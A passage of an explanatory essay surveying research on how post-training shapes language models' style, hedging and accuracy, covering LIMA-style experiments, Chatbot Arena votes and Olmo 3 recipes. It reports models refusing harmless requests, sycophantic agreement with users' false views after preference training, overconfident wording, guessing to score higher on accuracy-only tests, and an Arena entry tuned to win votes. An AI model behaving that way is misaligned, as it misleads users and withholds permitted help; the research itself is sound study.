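Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat's answers were about 11 times as long as the base model's on the disputed topics, and nearly four times as long on the open-ended questions. Part of the extra length was useful, because one chat answer often covered points that the base model made only across several attempts. What the chat model left out tended to be unhelpful. On disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. This changes what the answer claims, whether a reader might call it thorough or evasive,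 and a count of stylistic words would miss it.

### Answers without questions

Tuning might change few words and still be complicated, because it has to change the right ones. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak program may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but it could still be very hard to work out which of the other moves to change, and how. The researchers therefore tried to find out how crude an intervention could be and still work.

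"Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning" (Hewitt et al., 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on only the answers from LIMA's 1,030 examples, without the prompts. An automatic judge compared this model's responses with those of a copy trained on the full examples, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. The model trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the time, while the base model won 2.4% of the time against the same copy.

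The base model must therefore have had some ability to match answers to questions. To check, the researchers gave models a prompt with two well-written answers, one written for that prompt and one for another. The base model gave the right answer a higher probability 80.4% of the time. The copy trained on LIMA's full examples did so 77.4% of the time, so training hadn't improved this ability. The base model could tell a suitable answer from an unsuitable one, but it gave other kinds of text, such as a second question, a higher probability than either answer.

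Some of LIMA's answers begin by restating the question, so a model trained on answers alone could still have seen what was asked. Rewriting those answers made almost no difference to the result in OLMo 7B, a second base model. More generally, developers may have mixed example conversations into the pretraining data, in which case a "base" model has already had some tuning. This is less of a concern with OLMo, because its developers didn't deliberately include any, and it behaved much like Llama 2 when trained on answers alone.

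Training on a single narrow task also worked, though less well. These are the win rates for Llama 2 7B against the copy trained on LIMA:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Poems | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

A model trained only on poems answered a question about the names of US states in ordinary prose. The exception was a model trained on chess games, which answered nearly everything with a chess game.

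Fragments of layout carried over even when the rest of the format didn't. The recipe model opened its answer about state names with a hyphen, because every recipe in its training data began with a list of ingredients marked with hyphens. The mathematics model tended to end unrelated answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how its training solutions marked the result. Formatting that suits one kind of prompt can therefore appear in answers where it doesn't help. If demonstrators use bullet points mostly for recipes and travel plans, where they help, the model might still use them to answer a question about the founding of Oxford.

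The answers weren't always accurate, either. One of the narrowly trained models generated the false claim that Kentucky is named after a Colonel James Kent.

### Three rules written by hand

Hewitt and colleagues then dispensed with training altogether. They wrote three rules that give each possible next token *w* a score *s*(*w*), and used the scores to adjust the base model's probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}}(w) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w)\, e^{s(w)}$$

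A token with a score of 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to a token with no score, and a score of −1 does the reverse. One rule makes the model likelier to stop as its answer gets longer, another discourages repetition, and the last changes the scores of 15 fixed tokens. Some of the scores are:

| What the rule affects | Score | Relative chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the answer | Rises from 0 to 15 over 250 tokens | About 1,800 times higher at the halfway point |
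| Any token the answer has already used | −1.5 | About 4.5 times lower |
| "I" | −5 | About 150 times lower |
| "should" | −6 | About 400 times lower |
| List and heading marks, line breaks, exclamation marks | +1 | About 2.7 times higher |

The researchers penalised "I" and "should" because base models used such words to refuse harmless requests. Seven of the 15 tokens get a bonus. Six of these control layout, and the seventh is the exclamation mark, which the researchers added "for positivity". They were trying to make a text predictor resemble an assistant in as few steps as possible, and they still included formatting and cheerfulness.

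With all three rules, Llama 2 7B won 24.4% of its comparisons with the LIMA-trained copy, about as many as after training on poems or mathematics. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about stopping, 14.3% without the rule against repetition, and 16.3% without the 15 token changes. Learning when to stop, which has little to do with polish, seems to matter most. The researchers removed the layout bonuses together with the penalties on refusals, so the 16.3% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the bonuses.

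These rules are too simple to contain any knowledge of kickball or Broadway, so whatever the model says about those subjects comes from pretraining. The rules also work partly by triggering something the base model already does. They can nudge the model into starting a list, but a bullet mark loses its advantage once the answer has used it, because the penalty for repetition is larger than the bonus. The base model then has to continue the list.

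A model that wins 24.4% of the time is clearly worse than its opponent, and the researchers thought only one of their three published answers was really good. They had also adjusted the scores by hand on a separate set of 56 prompts. The experiment shows that a very simple change is enough to produce recognisable answers, but more complex changes could account for much of the gap between 24.4% and the 50% expected of an equally good model.

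### Retraining only the last layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure the superficial part of tuning directly. A language model processes the text so far through many layers, which combine information from different words. The result is a long list of numbers, *f*(*x*). A final output layer, *W*, turns that list into a score for each possible next token:

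$$\text{scores} = W f(x)$$

Chen and colleagues kept everything up to *f*(*x*) as it was in the base model and changed only the output layer, *W*. They trained the new layer to match the tuned model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. They reasoned that an output layer can restyle the model's choice of words but can't change how the model relates one word to another, so they would count the changes from tuning that the new layer recovered as superficial and the rest as deeper.

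They tested the models on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that checks for common falsehoods. The second score is the share of answers that were both true and informative, according to two automatic judges:

| Model | Maths: base | Maths: new output layer | Maths: tuned | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: new output layer | TruthfulQA: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
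| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 40% | 65% | 74% |

For the two Llama models, the new output layer recovered on average 58% of tuning's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. It also recovered the full gain on two safety tests, where both the tuned models and the altered base models stopped giving harmful or toxic answers. In mathematics, it recovered only about a quarter of Mistral's gain and less than two fifths of Qwen's.

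In one example, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the new output layer, it begins "To find the total cost" and correctly works out the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330, but adds them incorrectly, getting $894. The tuned model writes much the same working and gets the right total, $694.

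The opening phrase is stylistic, but it led the model to multiply before adding, which is most of the solution. The only other difference is a single digit, and a count of shifted tokens would weight it the same as any other token. So a change can matter even if it is stylistic or rare.

The output layer does not cleanly separate style from everything else. In Llama 2 7B it has about 131 million parameters, enough to learn much more than when to use numbered lists. If the base model's earlier layers already narrow an answer to two dates, a new output layer could learn to rank the correct one higher, which would change the content. Some habits of style may also depend on the earlier layers. For example, deciding whether a question has separate parts that deserve a list takes some understanding of the question, which comes mostly from those layers.

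Chen and colleagues trained the output layer on different questions from the same collections they used for testing. The layer may therefore have learned tricks that suit TruthfulQA, such as contradicting the questioner. They report that LIMA's examples and the URIAL prompt were less effective, but neither had this advantage. They also tested truthfulness on only 100 questions, so the difference between 66% and 68% is too small to be meaningful.

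Another experiment also suggests that much of the correction is restyling. The researchers learned a similar correction from the 7B chat model, in a form that other models with the same vocabulary could use, and applied it to the 13B base model. The 13B model's scores rose from 6.6% to 16.8% in mathematics and from 23% to 55% on TruthfulQA. Because the correction carried over to a different model, it probably reflects a fairly general way of answering.

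### Measuring adaptation in bits

*LIMA* counted training examples, Lin and colleagues counted words, and Chen and colleagues drew a line between layers. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts such measures on one scale by asking how long a computer program has to be to do a task well. A task *T* consists of a range of possible inputs, such as school mathematics problems, and a way of scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target:

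$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves word problems from scratch would have to be very long, because it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. The conditional complexity, *C*(*T*_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same target when it can use a model's weights, θ, without counting them toward its length. If the shortest program from scratch is long and the conditional complexity is small, the weights must contain most of what the task needs.

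The superficial alignment hypothesis was originally that knowledge and capability come almost entirely from pretraining. The researchers restate it in terms of length, as the claim that for many complex and useful tasks, a pretrained model needs only a short extra program to do well. They deliberately leave open what counts as short or as doing well, and instead plot the best score they can find at each length.

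Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so the researchers built many programs and measured their lengths. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and the code to fine-tune the model on them, and some contain small sets of extra weights. The programs store text compressed with the model itself. A token to which the model assigns a one in two chance of coming next takes one bit, and a token with a chance of one in 1,024 takes ten. Text in a familiar style therefore takes very few bits.

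Before adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. At least 2,832 of those bits were ordinary code, which leaves less than 200 bytes for the prompt or examples. A program of 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%. A program of about 500 bytes also greatly improved translation from English to French.

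### Does it matter that scores keep rising?

Raghavendra and colleagues had objected that accuracy in mathematics keeps rising with more examples. The restated hypothesis allows for this because every target score has its own complexity. A short program may be enough for 72%, while 78% takes one about 275 times as long, and the researchers hardly improved on 78.4% even with their largest programs. If the last few points require the largest increases in program length, one would expect accuracy to improve steadily as examples are added.

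This answers the objection, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Someone who needs 95% accuracy could fairly say that 78% isn't doing well, and the definition doesn't settle the disagreement. The measurements also can show that a short program exists but can't rule one out, since a better search might find it.

Some tasks seemed to need a lot of information. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score in mathematics only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of a complete new set of weights, so the program was replacing the model rather than adjusting it.

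The researchers also repeated the measurements after post-training, their term for everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Before post-training, the shortest program they found that reached Olmo3 7B's best mathematics score was about 625 kilobytes. Afterwards, a very short program was enough for strong performance, and programs longer than about one kilobyte made little further difference. This fits the idea that post-training brings out what a model has already learned.

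But the best scores rose too. SmolLM3's went from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on a test of following precise instructions. If no program for the pretrained model, however long, came close to the new score, easier access to an old ability can't be the whole explanation. The researchers point out that the developers included training data for both tests in post-training, so the models may have learned some of the skill there.

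### Short programs can carry knowledge

The length of a program measures how much it adds to a model, but not what kind of thing it adds. Suppose the task is to answer questions about when universities were founded, however the questions are worded. A base model that understands the questions but has never learned the dates could answer them with a program that lists the dates. At 30 bytes for each name and date, 5,000 universities would take about 150 kilobytes. Under the restated definition, this adaptation could be superficial even though it added only knowledge.

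A style made up of hundreds of small preferences about wording and layout might take a longer program to specify than useful reasoning advice such as "work out each amount before adding". The 2026 results are good evidence that pretrained models are easy to adapt, but they don't show that models learn only style from the adaptation.

Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program. For mathematics, the researchers could use 395,000 training examples in their search, but only the contents of the final program counted towards its length. Similarly, a developer might pay for thousands of demonstrations and then find that a page of instructions would have had much the same effect. But the developer might have needed to study the demonstrations to know what to write on that page.

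## Preference records and released models: which training stage adds the habits

If models get their habits from demonstrators, the habits should be visible after SFT. If the habits come from raters, they should appear later, in RLHF or whatever a developer uses in its place. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for the point at which models start to sound sure of themselves. (This is a different Zhou from the one who led LIMA.)

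### Hedges before and after RLHF

They counted weakeners, which are hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and strengtheners, which stress certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain". An answer with neither is a plain statement.

The researchers put 284 multiple-choice exam questions to nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models, using 49 different prompts. When the prompt simply asked the question, about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Most of the other prompts asked the models to express one or the other, and with those, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right more often than those that expressed doubt (53% against 32%), but nearly half of them were still wrong.

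To find where this leaning began, they gave the same prompts to three GPT-3 models from OpenAI. The base and SFT models used more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 also went from mostly hedges to mostly strengtheners between its base and chat versions, but the chat versions had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the change can't be attributed to either stage alone.

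This counts against blaming demonstrators alone. If they had been deleting hedges to please reviewers, the SFT model should have sounded surer than the base model. It didn't, so any effect they had was too small to make the model sound surer overall.

The evidence for that step still comes from only one set of three models. According to OpenAI's documentation, the SFT model came from a different base, and its training data included model answers that labellers had scored 7 out of 7, so labellers' approval had already partly shaped its training. The comparison also shows which kind of phrase each model preferred when most prompts asked for one, and a model that hedges readily on request can still leave hedges out of its other answers.

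### What the ratings penalised

Zhou and colleagues then tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time.

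The choices that had trained this reward model were much less lopsided:

| Kind of phrase | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Hedges and emphatic phrases were both slightly more common in the losing answers. When the researchers compared pairs directly, plain answers did a little better than emphatic ones, and hedged answers lost more often to both. The records therefore show a bias against hedging but no preference for emphatic certainty. Similarly, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated cautious answers lower without rating assertive ones much higher.

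A bias like that is enough to make a model sound sure, because if training removes the hedges, plain statements are left, and people read those as confident. In another experiment, 25 participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answers to hard questions about capitals. They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was plain, about as often as when it was emphatic. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

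Exposure to misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. In a 50-question game, one group saw five emphatic wrong answers among the first 20. The remaining 30 answers were hedged exactly when they were wrong, yet this group decided correctly on only 86% of them, compared with 98% for a group that had instead seen five hedged right answers.

Raters may have rejected hedged answers for being wrong rather than for being hedged. Hedged answers were right less often in the researchers' own test, and the preference counts don't control for accuracy. One of the four datasets is also called "synthetic", so some of the choices may not be human. The reward model might also have scored a hedge higher on a less certain topic, such as the founding of Oxford, since few people need a hedge about a capital city.

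RLHF does not always remove hedges; InstructGPT, for example, used too many. Its effect on a model's style seems to depend on what the raters like or have been told to like.

### Comparing the prose of base and tuned models

Larger studies of style mostly compare a base model with the released model. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started with 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and speech. They gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked for 500 more in the same style. They then compared the model's continuation with the human author's on 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

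Base Llama 3 models used most stylistic features at roughly human rates. The tuned Llama 3 models and GPT-4o wrote denser prose with more nouns. GPT-4o also used clauses like "leaning on his agility" at 5.3 times the human rate, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. One kind of classifier distinguished most models' writing from human writing with at least 93% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the base Llama models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a base Llama model came closest to human style in English.

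So tuning changes the style, and pretraining text alone doesn't explain it. But Llama's tuning included both demonstrations and preference training, and Reinhart and colleagues say they can't determine the cause more precisely without public records of the process. Dense, noun-heavy prose also isn't one of the four habits, though it may help an answer look learned.

Tuning can also reduce formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write ten essays. The base model produced 28 pieces of markup and the tuned model produced 5. Ten essays are a small sample, but since bullet points suit essays poorly, the result suggests that tuning teaches a model when to format as well as how.

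Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to link the words that chat models overuse to raters' preferences. They had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, and the base model used it 0.6 times. They then made pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the words the tuned model overused and one with few, and showed them to people in countries where AI companies often recruit annotators. These people picked the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

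That lean is small and may be chance. The main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. The second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts, but it tests whether the preference differs from zero rather than from 50%. When its figures are tested against 50%, the probability that a gap this large would arise by chance is about 0.13. In pairs containing "nuanced", the word that had risen most, people chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time.

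Juzek and Ward attribute the words to preference training partly because nobody had shown that instruction tuning causes them. But the assistant vocabulary that Lin and colleagues found also appeared in models without RLHF, so "nuanced" could have come from demonstrations as easily as from raters. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, a 2026 follow-up by Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, covers six model families and finds similar overuse of words such as "furthermore" and "crucial". Its measure of "preference shift" still compares only human text, base models and finished models, so despite its name it cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning.

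### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena's votes show what ordinary users reward, without a reviewer or an employer in the way. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which treats each win as a sign of the model's strength. In 2024 its researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described an adjustment for style in *Does Style Matter?*. It adds the difference in style between two answers to the formula:

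$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + w \cdot d)}}$$

Here *s* is a model's strength, *d* contains the differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages, and *w* contains the weights. The calculation estimates strengths and weights together, so a model that wins mainly when its answers are longer gets less credit for those wins.

Length mattered far more than formatting, with a weight of about 0.25 compared with 0.03 or less for each kind of formatting. An answer whose length relative to its rival's was one standard deviation above average had about 28% higher odds of winning. After adjustment for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

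The adjusted ranking is an imperfect measure of substance because the adjustment may remove credit for useful detail and doesn't correct for features it doesn't measure, such as warmth or a confident tone.

In April 2025 Meta showed how much a developer could gain by appealing to users' taste. It entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena, describing it as optimised for conversation, and the model took second place. The Arena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, in which it often wrote long, excited answers full of emojis. Meta had released a different version for download, which came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The Arena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human preferences.

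The case shows that two versions of a model can differ greatly in style and popularity. Meta didn't publish enough about the experimental version to show whether demonstrations, ratings or something else caused the difference. That version appealed to voters, so a developer can have reasons to want a chatty model that don't depend on what its annotators do.

### Guessing for marks

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model may also learn not to admit doubt from tests that only count right answers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers choose and advertise models by such scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

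Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains from answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which holds exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs three points.

OpenAI, where three of the paper's four writers worked, gave an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined more than half the questions. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

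Accuracy-only grading is a serious alternative to the explanation based on hurried reviewers, because it needs no human judge. It explains some habits better than others, though. Such a test usually gives "probably 1096" the same mark as "1096", so it penalizes a model for declining to answer but not for hedging. A bias among raters explains missing hedges more directly. Accuracy-only grading also gives a model no reason to add headings or a friendly summary.

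### Who writes the data now

Open training recipes show what has replaced the older use of human demonstrators and raters. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 family of models with SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. DPO trains on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, without a separate reward model.

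According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct version of Olmo 3 starts from a model that has already had SFT on reasoning, then trains on about 2.2 million more examples. These draw on several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. The paper doesn't report how many of the examples came from people.

The published data list for the institute's earlier recipe, Tülu 3, has about 940,000 SFT examples. Less than 2% come from its two collections of chat answers written by people, No Robots (9,500) and OpenAssistant (7,132). Another 100,000 examples from Aya bring the human-written share to about 12%, not counting older language tasks that people had labelled for other purposes. Commercial laboratories may well pay for more human writing, but they don't publish the figures.

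Olmo 3's preference data also makes little use of human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes its two main parts. In 125,000 pairs, an answer from a large Qwen model always counts as better than one from a tiny Qwen model. In another 125,000, a GPT model judged the answers. Even so, the 7B model agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO as before, and the rate stayed high through the final training stage. Training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the rate more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

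*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the larger Olmo 3.1, where the effect of a user's stated opinion on the model's answer rose from 19 points to 42 at the DPO stage. So preference training can make a model more sycophantic without the direct involvement of tired human raters. The Qwen and GPT models may have passed on human preferences from their own training, but that influence is much less direct than that of a reviewer working against a timer.

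SFT does some of the work as well. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that two open recipes concentrated more of the model's probability on its likeliest first token at every stage, starting with SFT. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how many plausible continuations Olmo 2 left open when writing stories:

| Model | Reduction from SFT | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
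| Olmo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The order changes with the size of the model, which is a reason not to attribute the habits to any one stage. These measures also describe the model's probabilities rather than its wording, so they can show near certainty even when the wording is hedged, as when a model gives a 99% probability to starting with "Probably".

Later stages can also make a model more reliable. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), DPO led Olmo 3 7B to make more supported claims and to decline to answer more often, and the final stage raised the share of its claims that were supported. These results suggest that not every stage after SFT adds bluff.

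### Hedging and correction in recent models

Early tests of released models found that they expressed uncertainty poorly. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) asked GPT and Gemini models factual questions, then sampled 20 more answers to each question to check for consistency. The models' first answers contained no hedges, even when the later answers contradicted them, though the prompt asked for at most one sentence, which left little room for doubts. When asked to hedge, the models sometimes did, but their hedges poorly matched how consistent their answers were.

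In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer models. They used a small model trained on people's judgements to convert each answer's wording into a confidence score. They then measured the average gap between that score and the share of answers that were right. On SimpleQA, asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge when unsure cut the gap from 54 points to 20. So the model could estimate its own uncertainty well enough to be useful, but its default wording didn't show it. The same request hardly helped GPT-5, whose gap stayed at 47.

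Tao and colleagues also showed that training on demonstrations can restore hedging. They measured how consistently Qwen3-8B answered 200 questions, had stronger models write replies with matching levels of confidence, and fine-tuned Qwen on 8,000 of those replies. They then tested it on different questions. Before fine-tuning, the confidence of Qwen's wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Afterward, it was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 44 points to 28. As in Kang and colleagues' experiment with "I don't know" answers, the hedges matched the model's own uncertainty.

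Developers now say in writing that they don't want these habits. In the first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, and a confident wrong answer below everything else, including no answer. In instructions published in 2025, Anthropic told its Claude 4 models not to open by praising the question and to avoid bullet points in explanations unless a user asked for them. These instructions were for finished models, so Anthropic had presumably found that training taught them to praise questions. In its constitution for Claude, from January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has.

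*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) suggests that the problem has partly changed form. It gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, requests from students and professors who wanted search terms or papers about a false statement. Across five languages, the models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers. But 29.4% of all answers mixed the correction with praise or agreement, and the agreement usually came first. Gemini did this in 60.1% of its answers.

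Here the models hedged their corrections, calling a false statement "an oversimplification" when they could have said it was wrong. The length of the answers made this worse, because the average answer ran to nearly 47 lines and the correction took up two or three.

In a study with 300 crowdworkers, English and German speakers reliably moved towards the truth only after an explicit correction with no praise around it. Even then, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate less than half the time, compared with 28.7% of the time after an indirect correction. Chinese speakers moved towards the truth only when an indirect correction followed agreement, so explicit correction may not work best everywhere. Some participants may have read past the correction because their task was to pick out search terms, but a student with an exam the next day might also read past it.
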